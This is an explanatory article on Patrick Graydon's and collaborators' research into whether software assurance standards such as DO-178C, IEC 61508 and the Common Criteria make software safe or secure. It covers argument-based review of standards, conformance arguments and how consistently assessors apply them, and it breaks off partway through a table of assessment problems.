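# Patrick Graydon's research on whether software safety standards work

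## What safety standards require and why their use is called an unplanned experiment

A software assurance standard sets requirements for how developers build and check safety- or security-critical software, so that other people can trust the result. Civil aviation uses DO-178C, the car industry uses ISO 26262, and IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general, including those that control industrial plants. Regulators and customers often accept software largely because it conforms to one of these standards. A small group of researchers has asked how anyone could find out whether conformance makes software safe.

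Patrick Graydon, one of that group, took his doctorate in computer science at the University of Virginia. He worked at the University of York and at Mälardalen University in Sweden before joining NASA's Langley Research Center. His main collaborators on the question are Tim Kelly, a professor at York until 2019 who specialised in safety arguments, and C. Michael Holloway, a senior research engineer at Langley who studies how much confidence in software-intensive systems is justified.

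### What DO-178C and IEC 61508 require

RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, published the first DO-178 in 1981. The current version is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B of 1992 in 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. US law does not require its use. An FAA advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C and its European equivalent, ED-12C, as one acceptable way to show that airborne software complies with airworthiness regulations. A company that chooses this way must follow the circular in all applicable respects. FAA (2025) lists a potential revision of the circular in connection with DO-395, a document in preparation on off-the-shelf software, open-source software and service history.

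DO-178C consists mainly of assurance requirements, called objectives. The number that apply depends on the software's assurance level, which depends on what would happen if the software failed. At Level A, a failure could cause or contribute to a catastrophe for the aircraft. At Level E, it would have no effect on what the aircraft can do or on the pilot's workload, according to *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), which covers the previous edition. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives as 71 at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. These counts are a poor guide to effort because some objectives take far more work to meet than others.

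A typical objective requires developers to review and analyse the software's high-level requirements to ensure that they satisfy the functional, performance and safety-related requirements of the wider system. Another concerns how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway point out that no objective in DO-178C specifies a direct measure of what the software contributes to system safety, or even of whether the software is correct.

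Safety requirements for aircraft concern events in operation, for instance that no catastrophic failure should occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Software assurance, as Rushby and colleagues observe, consists largely of examining static artifacts such as requirements, specifications, code and the links among them. Assessors do not expect to find faults this way, since a fault found so late would cast serious doubt on the whole development. The work gives them confidence that faults are rare, and from that people infer that failures will be improbable. Either inference could be weak, and a developer can meet every objective without learning how weak.

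IEC 61508 has a wider scope. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) trace it to the 1980s, when the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) recognised that computers were taking over safety functions. The standard, which they examined as the draft IEC 1508, sets out a lifecycle for hardware and software together, from first concept to decommissioning. Its users analyse risk to decide how much "safety integrity" a system needs, and it sets numerical targets for safety performance. The requirements in Part 3, which covers software, are often about process. For example, developers must apply a suitable coding standard to whatever programming language they choose. Most requirements in the draft were mandatory, whereas those of DO-178B were formally guidelines.

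As of late 2026, IEC 61508 is in its second edition, whose software part is dated 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). The third edition's software part was at the final approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to the project record from Albania's national standards body (DPS, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

Numerical targets for a system do not show what a given way of writing software achieves. This is the main objection of Mario Fusani and Giuseppe Lami, who assess software processes at an Italian research institute. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), they write that IEC 61508-3, ISO 26262 and DO-178B mostly prescribe requirements for the process, and that nobody has established a measurable relationship between those processes and the quality of what they produce. They judge that a declaration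 of conformance is not enough by itself to make a product fit for safe use.

Engineers call such standards prescriptive or process-based. They are somewhat less rigid than these names suggest, because developers may usually meet the spirit of a requirement in any appropriate way, and DO-178C explicitly permits alternative methods if the certifier agrees. A goal-based standard, such as the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-55, instead states what the developer must show and leaves most of the choice of evidence open. Goal-based standards are often used with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Some standards mix the two approaches. ISO 26262, for example, requires a safety case but also specifies evidence that it must include.

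Fenton and Neil think prescriptive standards suit mature technology, where engineers already know which designs are safe and an assessor only has to check that a product matches one. For novel systems, they favour assessing each system's risks, as Lord Cullen recommended for North Sea platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. They say most software is novel, but its standards imitate those of traditional engineering because people expect it.

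### The unplanned experiment

Doubts about software standards are much older than Graydon's work. Fenton and Neil found more than 250 standards that touched on software engineering, but no evidence that any existing one was effective, meaning that its proper use improves the resulting software cost-effectively. They were more troubled that standards were generally written so that nobody could ever determine whether they were effective. The requirements were often too imprecise to check objectively. Many standards recommended or mandated techniques that no one had validated, and avoided predicting the risks and benefits of the finished system.

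Nine years later, a committee of the US National Academies was similarly skeptical. In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), it judged that certification schemes for dependable software had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive. It also observed that developers of dependable systems do far more reviewing, documentation and testing than commercial developers, but use much the same underlying methods.

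Graydon and Holloway argue that relying on software safety standards amounts to an experiment. Somebody must decide whether to accept the risk of using a piece of software in a safety-critical role, and accepts it because the software conforms to an appropriate standard. This inference, which people often leave unstated, is good only if conformance is good evidence of acceptable safety, and Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that it is. So developers build the software, operators put it into service, and everyone learns afterwards whether the systems that contain it are safe. A planned experiment would also have a hypothesis and a scheme for collecting the data to test it. Unless developers, operators and regulators carefully gather well-chosen data and use them to assess the standard, the experiment is unplanned and unlikely to support a definite conclusion, however long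 it runs.

The argument leaves open whether the standards work. They may work very well, and defenders can cite aviation's excellent safety record. Defenders also point to problems that any good standard must address. For example, if a team loses track of which version of the code it tested, the test results are worth little, so a standard should require configuration management, the practice of controlling versions. Graydon and Holloway accept this example but do not think it shows that the standards work. A standard might cover every known necessary condition and still fail, because its requirements are too weak or because it omits a condition that nobody has identified.

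The missing explanation matters even if the safety record is good, and if anything it matters more the better the record is. Dewi Daniels, of the software verification company Verocel, gives probably the best reason. Daniels wrote that DO-178B appeared to work extremely well, but that 22 years after its publication there were no publicly available experimental data on its effectiveness. Meanwhile, people who wanted to cut costs argued that some of its objectives were unnecessary. If nobody knows which parts of the standard, or of the habits around it, keep aircraft safe, the industry could drop one that matters and find out through an accident.

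Daniels's paper was one of several position papers for AESSCS 2014, a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised to turn the unplanned experiment into a planned one. It took place on 13 May 2014 in Newcastle upon Tyne, alongside the European Dependable Computing Conference. Two NASA reports came out of it, both with the main title *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. The technical memorandum (Graydon and Holloway, 2015) summarises the positions and the discussion that followed. The shorter paper arranges the ideas by what a study would test, what it would examine and how, and includes some that its authors do not necessarily endorse.

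The keynote speaker, John McDermid of York, doubted that anyone could show a direct link between standards and accidents. Dangerous software failures should be too rare to measure, and McDermid (2014) gave two more reasons in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*. Safety also depends on engineers' skill, management, tools and resources, so it is very hard to isolate the standard's contribution. Standards also come out of a social process, do not describe what any company does, and leave a great deal to interpretation. If McDermid is right, researchers need to test for some other effect.

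### What it would mean for a standard to work

Few standards state an effect that a researcher could test. ISO 26262 offers guidance to "help avoid" risks from failing electronics in cars, but that wording doesn't specify how much risk should remain. Graydon and Holloway report that there is no wide agreement on what it means for a standard to work, partly because people have two different goals in mind.

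One goal is correctness, meaning that the software does what its specification requires. Daniels describes the purpose of DO-178B in these terms. Virginie Wiels of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA also treated correctness as the goal in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014). As a thought experiment, Wiels proposed trying to prove the theorem "if a software conforms to a standard, then it is correct", without claiming that a proof was possible.

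The other goal is safety, which concerns what the whole system does to people. DO-178C takes its software requirements from a safety analysis that engineers carry out under other guidance, and concentrates on showing that the software meets them. But suppose a car maker fits a radio that turns itself up as the car speeds up. The radio needs a data link to the engine's control unit, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes or the lights. The car could then be less safe than one with a plainer radio, even if all its software matched its specification exactly.

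Drawing on the workshop's ideas, Graydon and Holloway distinguish four possible meanings of "works". The closest to ordinary usage is that a standard reduces and limits the uncertainty in a claim about the software's behaviour or its effect on safety. In this sense, each assurance requirement is a filter that may catch faults the others miss. McDermid divides the uncertainty into doubts about the requirements, which he calls essential, and doubts about the implementation, which he calls accidental. Suppose a developer claims that a program meets its safety requirements because it passed tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic. Run-time errors could still undermine the claim. A code review or an analysis tool would lessen that doubt, but the claim would then depend partly on the reviewer's competence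 or the tool's integrity. On McDermid's view, better standards and higher assurance levels leave less doubt of this kind.

This definition matters most to someone deciding whether to put software into service, but it is also the hardest to apply. Graydon and Holloway think too little is currently known to claim that a standard does or does not work in this sense.

Under a more modest definition, a standard works if it makes developers less likely to make certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them. Researchers can draw the list of mistakes from past accidents, so the effort goes to things that are known to matter. But such lists become outdated. For example, a ban on most backward jumps may once have prevented errors in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, but the rule doesn't apply to software in most modern languages.

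Standards might also work by influencing developers and firms. Developers who study a standard may pick up good habits that would improve their systems even if no one assessed them. A standard may also be hard enough to meet that incompetent firms stay out of the market. Several participants at AESSCS thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without a standard. If so, the benefit comes mostly from improving weaker teams or keeping incompetent firms out, and a study of successful projects could miss it.

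Finally, a standard may give assessors leverage. An assessor who can withhold approval can press a developer to adopt a safer design or better tools, whatever the standard requires. If standards work this way, they may improve safety even when their requirements are ambiguous or incomplete. But the improvement then depends entirely on the assessors, who must be able to tell an acceptably safe system from an unsafe one, or at least recognise a safer alternative.

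Whether a gain in safety is worth its cost is unavoidably a political decision, but research can inform it if studies measure both which standard works better and by how much. The answer may also depend on the application. DO-178C sets its levels by the effect of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants. For a drone with nobody on board, losing the aircraft may matter far less than colliding with one that carries people, so a standard aimed at preventing collisions might give more safety for the money.

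### The text, its application and the recipe

Once researchers have settled on a definition, they still have to choose what to examine. The text of a standard is the easiest thing to study, because anyone who can afford a copy can read it, no company has to release confidential records, and one researcher can do the work alone. Graydon and Kelly studied the text of the Common Criteria, a security standard, to reconstruct its implicit argument. But the text may be a poor guide to what developers do. One British defence standard applies to equipment ranging from soldiers' personal kit to aircraft carriers, so its wording can hardly determine what they do in each case. Even where practice is predictable, the effect of a given requirement on safety may be unknown.

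A study of the standard as applied would use bug, incident and accident reports from real projects. These reports would reflect differences in how people interpret the standard, as well as influences that no one thought to include in the study. For instance, if office layout affects how many defects programmers introduce, the data should show variation that the study's other factors cannot explain. But most of the data belong to private firms, which may fear that sharing them would help a competitor or invite a lawsuit. Practice also changes, so records of older projects may not describe the systems that people want to know about now.

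The remaining target is the recipe, Graydon and Holloway's term for the combination of techniques a developer uses to conform to a standard. Many recipes could satisfy DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway think the most common one has requirements at several levels of detail, reviews that trace each level to the one above, and tests at every stage from single units to the whole system. They suggest that, because standards allow such freedom, the efficacy of each recipe may be at least as interesting as that of each standard. Findings about a recipe would also apply, to some degree, to any project that uses it, including one under a goal-based standard.

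Such a study cannot easily separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the certification that accompanies it. Developers who know that an outside auditor will inspect their work may take more care. If so, their results would overstate how well the same recipe works for a company that checks its own conformance.

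## What reading a standard as an argument shows

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, argue that assurance standards need a more structured review than software standards usually get, which is a committee inviting interested parties to comment on a draft. Comments work well enough for XML, a format for exchanging data. XML aims at compatibility, so it succeeds if it clearly separates conforming documents from the rest and enough people adopt it, and reviewers can point out unclear wording and anything that would stop them using it. Assurance standards work indirectly, through properties of the software and its development, so somebody also has to judge whether those properties justify the conclusion that people draw from them, which comments on a draft may never address.

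Their method treats a standard as an implied argument for whatever its users want conformance to show. An analyst writes the argument down, criticises it, and then checks which criticisms apply to the standard itself.

### Capturing the argument

The analyst starts with the main claim, which need not appear in the standard, because the analyst is evaluating the standard as people use it and each use needs its own evaluation. Next, the analyst turns each assurance requirement into a claim and the evidence for it. For example, DO-178B requires reviews and analyses of the source code to cover uninitialised variables. The analyst turns this into a claim that the code never uses a variable before giving it a value, with the results as evidence. Finally, the analyst works out the purpose of each group of requirements, usually from the explanatory text, and adds intermediate claims that link the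 detailed ones to the main claim.

The analyst must not fix the standard's flaws while capturing its argument. If a step is missing from the standard's reasoning, it should be missing from the captured argument too, and confusing wording should stay as it is. A reviewer can then find those flaws by examining the argument.

Graydon and Kelly drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for assurance arguments. Rectangles are claims, circles are references to evidence, and arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. Rounded boxes give context, such as a definition of "adequately safe", and parallelograms give the strategy that connects a claim to the ones below it. In an argument about a factory robot, the top rectangle might be the claim that the robot is adequately safe. A parallelogram below it might give the strategy of addressing each hazard in turn,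 and a circle might refer to tests in which the robot stopped short of a worker in its path.

Graydon and Kelly tried the method on the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products. It has a wide international audience and takes the same indirect approach as software safety standards. Evaluators check a product against its security target, a document that sets out the security problem, what the product must do about it and which assurance requirements apply. The standard offers seven ready-made packages of assurance requirements, EAL 1 to EAL 7. The higher-numbered packages are intended to give more assurance. The main claim, which Graydon and Kelly took from the standard's security model, is that the product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise the risk to assets.

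One family of requirements, labelled ALC_DVS, concerns security at the developer's own site, where an intruder or a dishonest employee might tamper with a product before any customer receives it. The family yields three claims:

| What the standard requires | Claim in the argument | Evidence | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security documentation describes all the measures necessary to protect the design and implementation | The policies cover every necessary measure | The documentation | EAL 3–7 |
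| The evaluator confirms that the developer applies the measures | The developer follows the policies | The evaluators' report on site visits | EAL 3–7 |
| The documentation justifies the level of protection | The measures protect the product well enough | The rationale in the documentation | EAL 6–7 |

Together these support the broader claim that the measures against threats at the developer's site are adequate. The standard's statement of objectives for the family describes the family's subject but gives no objective, so Graydon and Kelly took the claim from a nearby application note. At EAL 3 to 5, the captured argument reaches the same conclusion as at EAL 6 and 7, but without a rationale for why the chosen measures are enough.

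### Criticising the argument

The analyst reviews the argument in fragments of a few related steps. For each fragment, the analyst:

1. looks for vague wording that readers might misinterpret;
2. draws out implicit assumptions;
3. judges whether each assumption is necessary and reasonable;
4. searches for well-known fallacies;
5. checks whether supposedly independent lines of reasoning depend on the same sub-argument;
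6. considers whether some expected practice is missing that could practicably strengthen the argument;
7. asks whether bad experience with similar systems provides counterevidence;
8. judges, subjectively, how strong the argument is.

The sixth check needs a rule for how much evidence a standard should demand, since more evidence would nearly always help a little. Graydon and Kelly use a principle that Brian Randell first proposed, "as confident as reasonably practicable". The analyst first asks whether the evidence is obviously sufficient or grossly insufficient for the risk. For the wide range of cases between these extremes, the principle requires every useful form of evidence unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk multiplied by the expected gain in confidence. If some developers could not reasonably provide the evidence, the standard can let them show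 that the cost would be disproportionate in their case.

Graydon and Kelly admit that not everyone accepts this rule, but they consider it the only reasonable one for general use. Its weakness is that it relies on an expected gain in confidence that is largely unmeasured. Analysts have to estimate that gain from experience, so two analysts with different views of what reviews or tests achieve could produce different lists of missing evidence.

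The last step, called issue sentencing, guards against the analyst's own mistakes. The analyst checks each issue against the standard to see what defect, if any, it reflects. If the argument uses an undefined term but the standard defines it, the analyst made a mistake in capturing the argument and drops the issue. The analyst keeps any issue that reflects a real deficiency in the standard.

### What the Common Criteria study found

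Graydon did the analysis alone over several weeks. He found 173 issues, discarded 52 (30%) and kept 121. Sixty of those he kept concerned missing or inadequate evidence. Another 28 concerned explanations, where the stated objective claimed more than the evidence could show or less than the argument needed. The other 33 mostly concerned vague wording.

The two researchers had set thresholds for the share of issues that came from mistakes in capturing the argument. Under 10% would be excellent, and over 90% would mean that the method was infeasible. The result, 30%, was well below the upper threshold, but that threshold was very lenient, because a method could pass even if eight in ten of the issues were spurious. The 30% also includes only the mistakes that the analyst recognised in his own work.

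The individual issues are better evidence than the totals. One issue is that the Common Criteria did not require developers to measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests execute. Tests had to cover every subsystem in the design from EAL 3, and every module that implements security functions from EAL 5, but a test can exercise a module and leave much of its code unexecuted. DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical software and at least statement coverage, in which tests execute every statement, for some less critical software. Coverage tools were readily available, so Graydon and Kelly thought statement coverage should be practical even at EAL 3.

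Another issue is whether the delivered product was built from the source code that the evaluators saw. If it was not, they learn nothing about the product by reviewing or analysing that code. From EAL 4 up, the source had to be detailed enough to generate the product without further design decisions, and the developer's configuration management system had to support automated production. A developer could meet both requirements and still build the product some other way. At EAL 6 and 7, the evaluator had to confirm that the production procedures resulted in the product supplied for testing, but might overlook subtle differences. Graydon and Kelly suggested automating builds and keeping the logs, with a signed checklist for any steps that could not be automated. They thought this practical even at lower levels.

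The third example is the word "tested", which the standard did not define. At EAL 3 to 5, the developer had to show that all interfaces to the security functions "have been tested". One developer might try a single ordinary input, while another might try boundary values and deliberately invalid ones. Evaluators could consult a companion document, the Common Methodology, which Graydon and Kelly left out of their analysis to judge the standard by itself. Its wording, which also appears in guidance from Sweden's certification body, FMV, requires only that the developer map every interface to tests. Graydon and Kelly call this the least rigorous possible reading.

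The Common Methodology exists to clarify the standard but does not always make it stricter, so omitting the methodology may not be unfair. For example, a security target must include an explanation of why its assurance requirements were chosen. Under the methodology, any explanation is acceptable if it does not obviously contradict the rest of the security target, so having one does not show that somebody has judged the choice appropriate, as readers might assume.

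### How far the findings go

Graydon had a background in high-integrity systems but no particular expertise in security, so he could not systematically apply the seventh check, on bad experience with similar systems. The paper argues that this should have made him less likely to find interesting issues. That is a fair point about issues he missed, but a non-specialist may also raise issues that matter little. Several of his proposed improvements, including structural coverage and testing at unit, integration and system level, came from safety engineering. The study does not test whether they would be as effective against an attacker.

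He and Kelly also had no objective measure of whether an issue was interesting. They published 15 of the issues they considered most serious so readers could decide for themselves. The three above do seem serious, since each concerns something a buyer would probably assume the evaluation had settled.

The evidence that the method works better than ordinary review is weaker. Graydon and Kelly used it to find problems that remained in the Common Criteria after several rounds of review and revision, but a careful engineer who spent the same weeks simply reading the standard might have found many of them too. They explicitly say that they did not compare the two approaches head to head, and they do not claim that every issue was new. In *Can software engineering methods give us better software safety standards?*, Inge (2023) tried other structured techniques on a British defence standard, Def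 Stan 00-055, and found them helpful for review. This supports the general idea that structured methods can help reviewers, but Inge did not compare them with ordinary review either.

A gap in the standard's text does not show that any product is insecure, because experienced evaluators might apply a flawed standard well and a developer might measure coverage without being told to. Graydon and Kelly accept the point about evaluators and do not claim that the Common Criteria is without merit. Their conclusion is about how much confidence an evaluation justifies if people follow the standard as written. If evaluators do more than the text requires, the extra confidence comes from their work rather than from the standard, and a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how much they did.

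The edition they studied, version 3.1 revision 3 of 2009, is no longer current. Common Criteria (2022) was the first major revision since 2017, and ISO (2026) published a further edition of the part on assurance requirements in May 2026. At least two changes in the 2022 edition bear on the study's issues. The evaluation laboratory atsec (2024) lists a new family of requirements that uses development artifacts to help determine whether the development process can be trusted. This is close to the concern about builds, but the family applies to an evaluation only if the chosen package includes it or the security target adds it.

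The other change concerns formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of a product's security policy. Graydon and Kelly had objected that the standard didn't require evidence that such a model was correct or covered every security requirement it could. According to ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), the 2022 edition requires the model to cover a product's entire security functionality. That largely deals with the objection about coverage, though a complete model can still be wrong. Neither change requires structural coverage or defines "tested".

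### The argument implicit in DO-178C

Graydon and Kelly looked only briefly at two safety standards, DO-178B and Part 3 of IEC 61508, to see whether an analyst could capture their arguments in the same way. Both standards describe the required evidence in detail. IEC 61508 also explains in detail why the evidence matters, whereas DO-178B explains less than either IEC 61508 or the Common Criteria. For example, DO-178B requires developers to record, approve and implement changes, but gives no reason. An analyst might have to guess the reason, and Graydon and Kelly would count the missing explanation itself as a flaw. They did not criticise either standard's argument, so their 121 issues are not evidence about aircraft or industrial software.

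Holloway had meanwhile begun to reconstruct the argument in DO-178C for NASA and the FAA. In *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), he sorted the 71 objectives for Level A software by their probable role. He expected 21 to belong to the main argument that the software is correct, 36 to belong to a separate argument about how much confidence the evidence deserves, and 14 to set the context. Statement coverage, for instance, belongs to the confidence argument because a program may be correct even if the tests never reached some of its statements, but there is less reason to believe it is.

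Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, completed the reconstruction. They kept to the standard's own words where possible, speculated as little as they could, and left all evaluation until the argument was finished. For Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It has two main supports:

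- The software's high-level requirements properly refine the requirements that the wider system places on it.
- The executable code properly refines those high-level requirements.

Both supports concern correctness, but the conclusion also concerns safety. Holloway and Graydon think the step from correctness to safety is justified for aircraft because of the separate safety process, which also sets the software's level and examines any new requirements that emerge during development. Without that process, a team could follow DO-178C and correctly implement a dangerous requirement. They add that DO-178C alone would work badly in an industry whose software developers normally write their own requirements.

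The lower parts of the argument contain much less reasoning. At Level D, three points support the claim about high-level requirements: the requirements comply with the system requirements, they are accurate and consistent, and developers can trace them to the system requirements. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why these three points are enough, so Holloway and Graydon could only write that showing them is sufficient for Level D. This restates the conclusion, and they had to do the same in many other places.

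They could have filled in plausible reasons, but they expected every reader to dispute some of them. The committee behind DO-178C had already tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little on why, and even less on why each objective applied at some levels and not others. So better drafting alone would not have supplied the missing reasons.

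The reconstruction also showed that the argument assumes project documents are, among other things, complete, consistent and unambiguous. However, no objective directly requires developers to show that their software requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suspect that assessors differ in how much proof of completeness they demand, which may explain some of the reported variation in the effort needed for approval.

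Holloway and Graydon still judged the main argument generally adequate in the abstract. They found the supporting arguments hard to assess without a real project's documents, and proposed building an assurance case for a realistic product next. Their assessment is much gentler than the Common Criteria study's, but the two can't be compared directly. They aimed to represent DO-178C faithfully, and did not go through it requirement by requirement looking for evidence it should have demanded.

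### Testing assurance levels and soundness

A proposal by McDermid bears on the committee's disagreement over levels. He would test whether higher levels in a standard reduce uncertainty more than lower ones. He uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim comes with an explicit qualification and the possible rebuttals that make the qualification necessary. An analyst lists what could undermine each claim, such as complicated dependencies in the data that tests might miss, and then checks which of these doubts each level's requirements counter.

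Experts could first do this on paper. Researchers could then run an artificial experiment, perhaps with students, and finally use data from companies. Each stage is harder than the one before, and the paper review would show whether the later stages were worth attempting. McDermid speculated that some standards, including the railway software standard EN 50128, would fail because of how they state their requirements, but he did not report running the test. A failure would be quite damaging, since developers would be paying for extra work that added no confidence. A pass would be less informative, because the levels can be in the right order and still leave too much doubt at the highest level.

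Wiels takes a stricter criterion from formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove things about programs. When a program is too complex to check directly, engineers often check a simplified version, or abstraction. For instance, they can replace each number by its sign to find out whether a multiplication gives a negative result. An abstraction is sound if whatever they prove about the simplified version also holds for the real program. It should also be practical to use and precise enough to avoid many false alarms.

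On this view, DO-178C is an abstraction too. Nobody can verify directly that the embedded software is correct, so people verify objectives about its requirements, design and code. Wiels considers this practical, though expensive at the most critical levels, and sees no real problem with false alarms. But people have found bugs in certified software, so the abstraction is unsound.

That conclusion follows from a single bug, so it is of limited use to a regulator. Assurance standards concern degrees of confidence, but a standard that let through one minor bug every decade would be as unsound in this sense as one that let through hundreds. Wiels's discussion of causes is more useful. The objectives themselves may be inadequate, or they may be adequate but the developer may not have worked thoroughly enough to meet them. Wiels would distinguish the two by formalising the standard and trying to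 prove it sound. To explain a particular bug, though, an investigator would also need to know what the developer did to meet each objective and what the assessor accepted.

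## What experience with conformance assessment shows

What a developer does to meet an objective and what an assessor accepts both depend on how each reads the standard. If two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same software, a buyer would learn little from a declaration of conformance, however good the standard was. In 2012, Graydon and Kelly, with Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins of York and John Knight of the University of Virginia, proposed that developers write down exactly why they believe their software conforms.

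### Why people interpret standards differently

Some requirements are high-level goals. For example, CAP 670 SW01, a British standard for air traffic services, requires that other software not interfere with software that implements safety requirements. "Interfere" has to include competition for the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) if those safety requirements limit how long a task may take, because such competition can slow the task down. That reading is too broad if no safety requirement concerns timing.

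Other requirements are vague on purpose, so that one standard can suit many systems. IEC 61508 requires developers to select and justify a set of techniques. For timing, they may guarantee a maximum cycle time, use a time-triggered design, guarantee a maximum response time to events, or justify another technique.

Developers can also meet the wording of a requirement without achieving its purpose. IEC 61508 requires source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", and requires developers to review each module. The standard's writers may have expected reviewers to check the code for clarity, calculate suitable metrics and make sure someone fixed any problems they found. A team that looked only for logic errors could truthfully say it had reviewed every module, even if the code was still unreadable.

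### Conformance arguments

A conformance argument is a structured argument that the evidence is enough to show that a product adequately meets a standard's requirements. It addresses each requirement in turn, whereas a typical safety argument addresses each hazard in turn to show that a system is adequately safe. A conformance argument can be sound even if nobody has a good reason to think that conformance makes the product safe, so it can show what a claim of conformance means but not that the standard works.

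Developers can use one in three ways:

- If they assess their own conformance, they can use it to find gaps and to question their reading of the standard.
- If an independent assessor is involved, they can submit it with the evidence.
- They can write it before an independent assessment, as a private check, and not submit it.

In each case they can also show the argument to customers. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer wants to reuse an operating system designed for cars. The manufacturer could learn from the argument how the system conformed to a car standard, and so which parts might count towards DO-178B. A certificate would establish only that the system conformed in some way.

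The published example concerns software for a commercial aircraft and DO-178B's objective that the source code be accurate and consistent. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. The code meets the objective if it is free of the conditions that would violate it. These include uninitialised variables, arithmetic overflow, data corruption from conflicting tasks, and floating-point exceptions, which are run-time errors in calculations with fractional numbers.
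2. Floating-point exceptions arise only if the program divides by zero or stores a value outside the permitted range. The argument states this as an explicit assumption.
3. A formal technique called the Floating-Point Analysis Method (FPAM) shows that neither happens. Division by zero needs special care because computers store these numbers approximately, and may round a very small divisor to zero.
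4. For division by zero, FPAM identifies how the program represents the numbers and supplies rules for reasoning about the errors. Engineers use those rules to show that no such division occurs.
5. Two items of evidence support this. One documents FPAM's model of possible errors and its rules. The other refers to three reports of test cases in which FPAM confirmed that there was no division by zero, where engineers would previously have had to test the code further.

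The reasoning is easy to question once someone has written it down. An assessor could ask whether floating-point exceptions have other causes, such as taking the square root of a negative number, and whether reports of what FPAM can do show that anyone applied it properly to this program.

There is little evidence that conformance arguments help. The five researchers built them with industrial partners for aerospace, automotive and naval applications, so engineers can evidently write them. They showed the complete argument behind the floating-point example to auditors from certification authorities in the United States and Europe, who found that it helped them understand the FPAM evidence. But the researchers did not run a controlled comparison with auditors who lacked the argument, or measure whether assessors agreed more often when they had one.

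Assessors may agree more when they judge an argument, because it can replace the question of whether a test plan is adequate with a narrower one, such as whether the plan is adequate to detect defects in the code's branches and loops, given that the tests achieve MC/DC. The narrower question leaves less room for disagreement. But a full argument contains many narrow questions, and assessors might disagree about several of them.

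The researchers concede that a standard could make it harder to meet only the letter of a requirement by prescribing the evidence in more detail. To show that code is readable, for example, it could require inspectors with certain qualifications to examine a random sample of a fixed size. But this would also rule out other methods, even ones that gave more confidence. A rule that fixed how to measure branch coverage, for instance, might exclude programming languages that the measure doesn't suit.

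Critics might add that assessors would have to follow new reasoning for every product. The researchers expect developers to prefer familiar evidence because it is cheaper and less risky, and they suggest publishing patterns, reusable outlines of accepted arguments with notes on their pitfalls. Experience with patterns for safety arguments is not very encouraging. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found very few reports of reuse, especially between organisations, though they think this is mainly because few people publish their experiences.

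### How far assessors agree

Graydon and his colleagues were partly responding to anecdotes about developers who shop around for lenient assessors. At workshops held for the FAA in 1998, participants similarly alleged that companies moved between its certification offices in search of favourable treatment. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) followed the workshops with a survey, described in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*. It reached more than 400 developers, aircraft manufacturers and engineers whom the FAA authorises to approve work on its behalf, and 300 responded.

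The survey supports the complaint about inconsistency better than the one about shopping around. Of 52 respondents who had dealt with more than one office, 39 said they had received inconsistent guidance, interpretations or procedural requirements within three years. About half of the 39 called the differences fundamental, and 61% reported major additional costs. Differences in how offices interpreted DO-178B were among those that mattered most. But the main reason respondents gave for using several offices was their customers' location, although a company that did shop around might not have said so.

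Another result suggests that practice can differ greatly from what the standard says. DO-178B requires developers to identify derived requirements, which are design features that they cannot trace directly to a higher-level requirement, and to submit them to a system safety assessment. Only 9% of respondents said they did exactly this, while 40% said they traced the feature to a somewhat related requirement instead. Yet 22.6% said that derived requirements had led to a safety-related change in a system's design. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the argument in DO-178C, the step from correct software to safe software depends partly on this assessment, so a developer who skips it weakens the argument.

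These figures are old and come almost entirely from industry. Hayhurst and colleagues could not draw a random sample because there was no public list of practitioners. Still, the figures are more informative than anecdotes, and they concern the standard that people most often cite as a success.

Experience with security evaluation was similar in the same period. In *Information Assurance* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office examined the American scheme for evaluating products against the Common Criteria. It reported that evaluations at EAL 4 took nine to 24 months and cost $140,000 to $340,000. Vendors chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated the price with it. This could reward lenient laboratories, although a government body also reviewed their results.

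Officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and that evaluations led to two or three fixes on average. This is some evidence that evaluation helped, but a vendor could withdraw a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and the scheme had never collected the data needed to measure its effectiveness. The laboratories had information on flaws and fixes, but officials said that non-disclosure agreements with vendors made it hard to collect.

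Confidentiality also limits what assessors can report themselves. Fusani and Lami write that independent evaluators each have their own way of interpreting conformance. They have also seen engineers issue documents late, to show to inspectors, when the documents should have guided the work. They list six problems from their experience:

| Problem | Result or risk |
|---|---|
| EN 50128, a railway software standard, lacks guidance on management | An important European train project failed, with a significant financial loss |
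| Stakeholders disagreed about using IEC 61508-3 | A large European project for infrastructure control software stalled |
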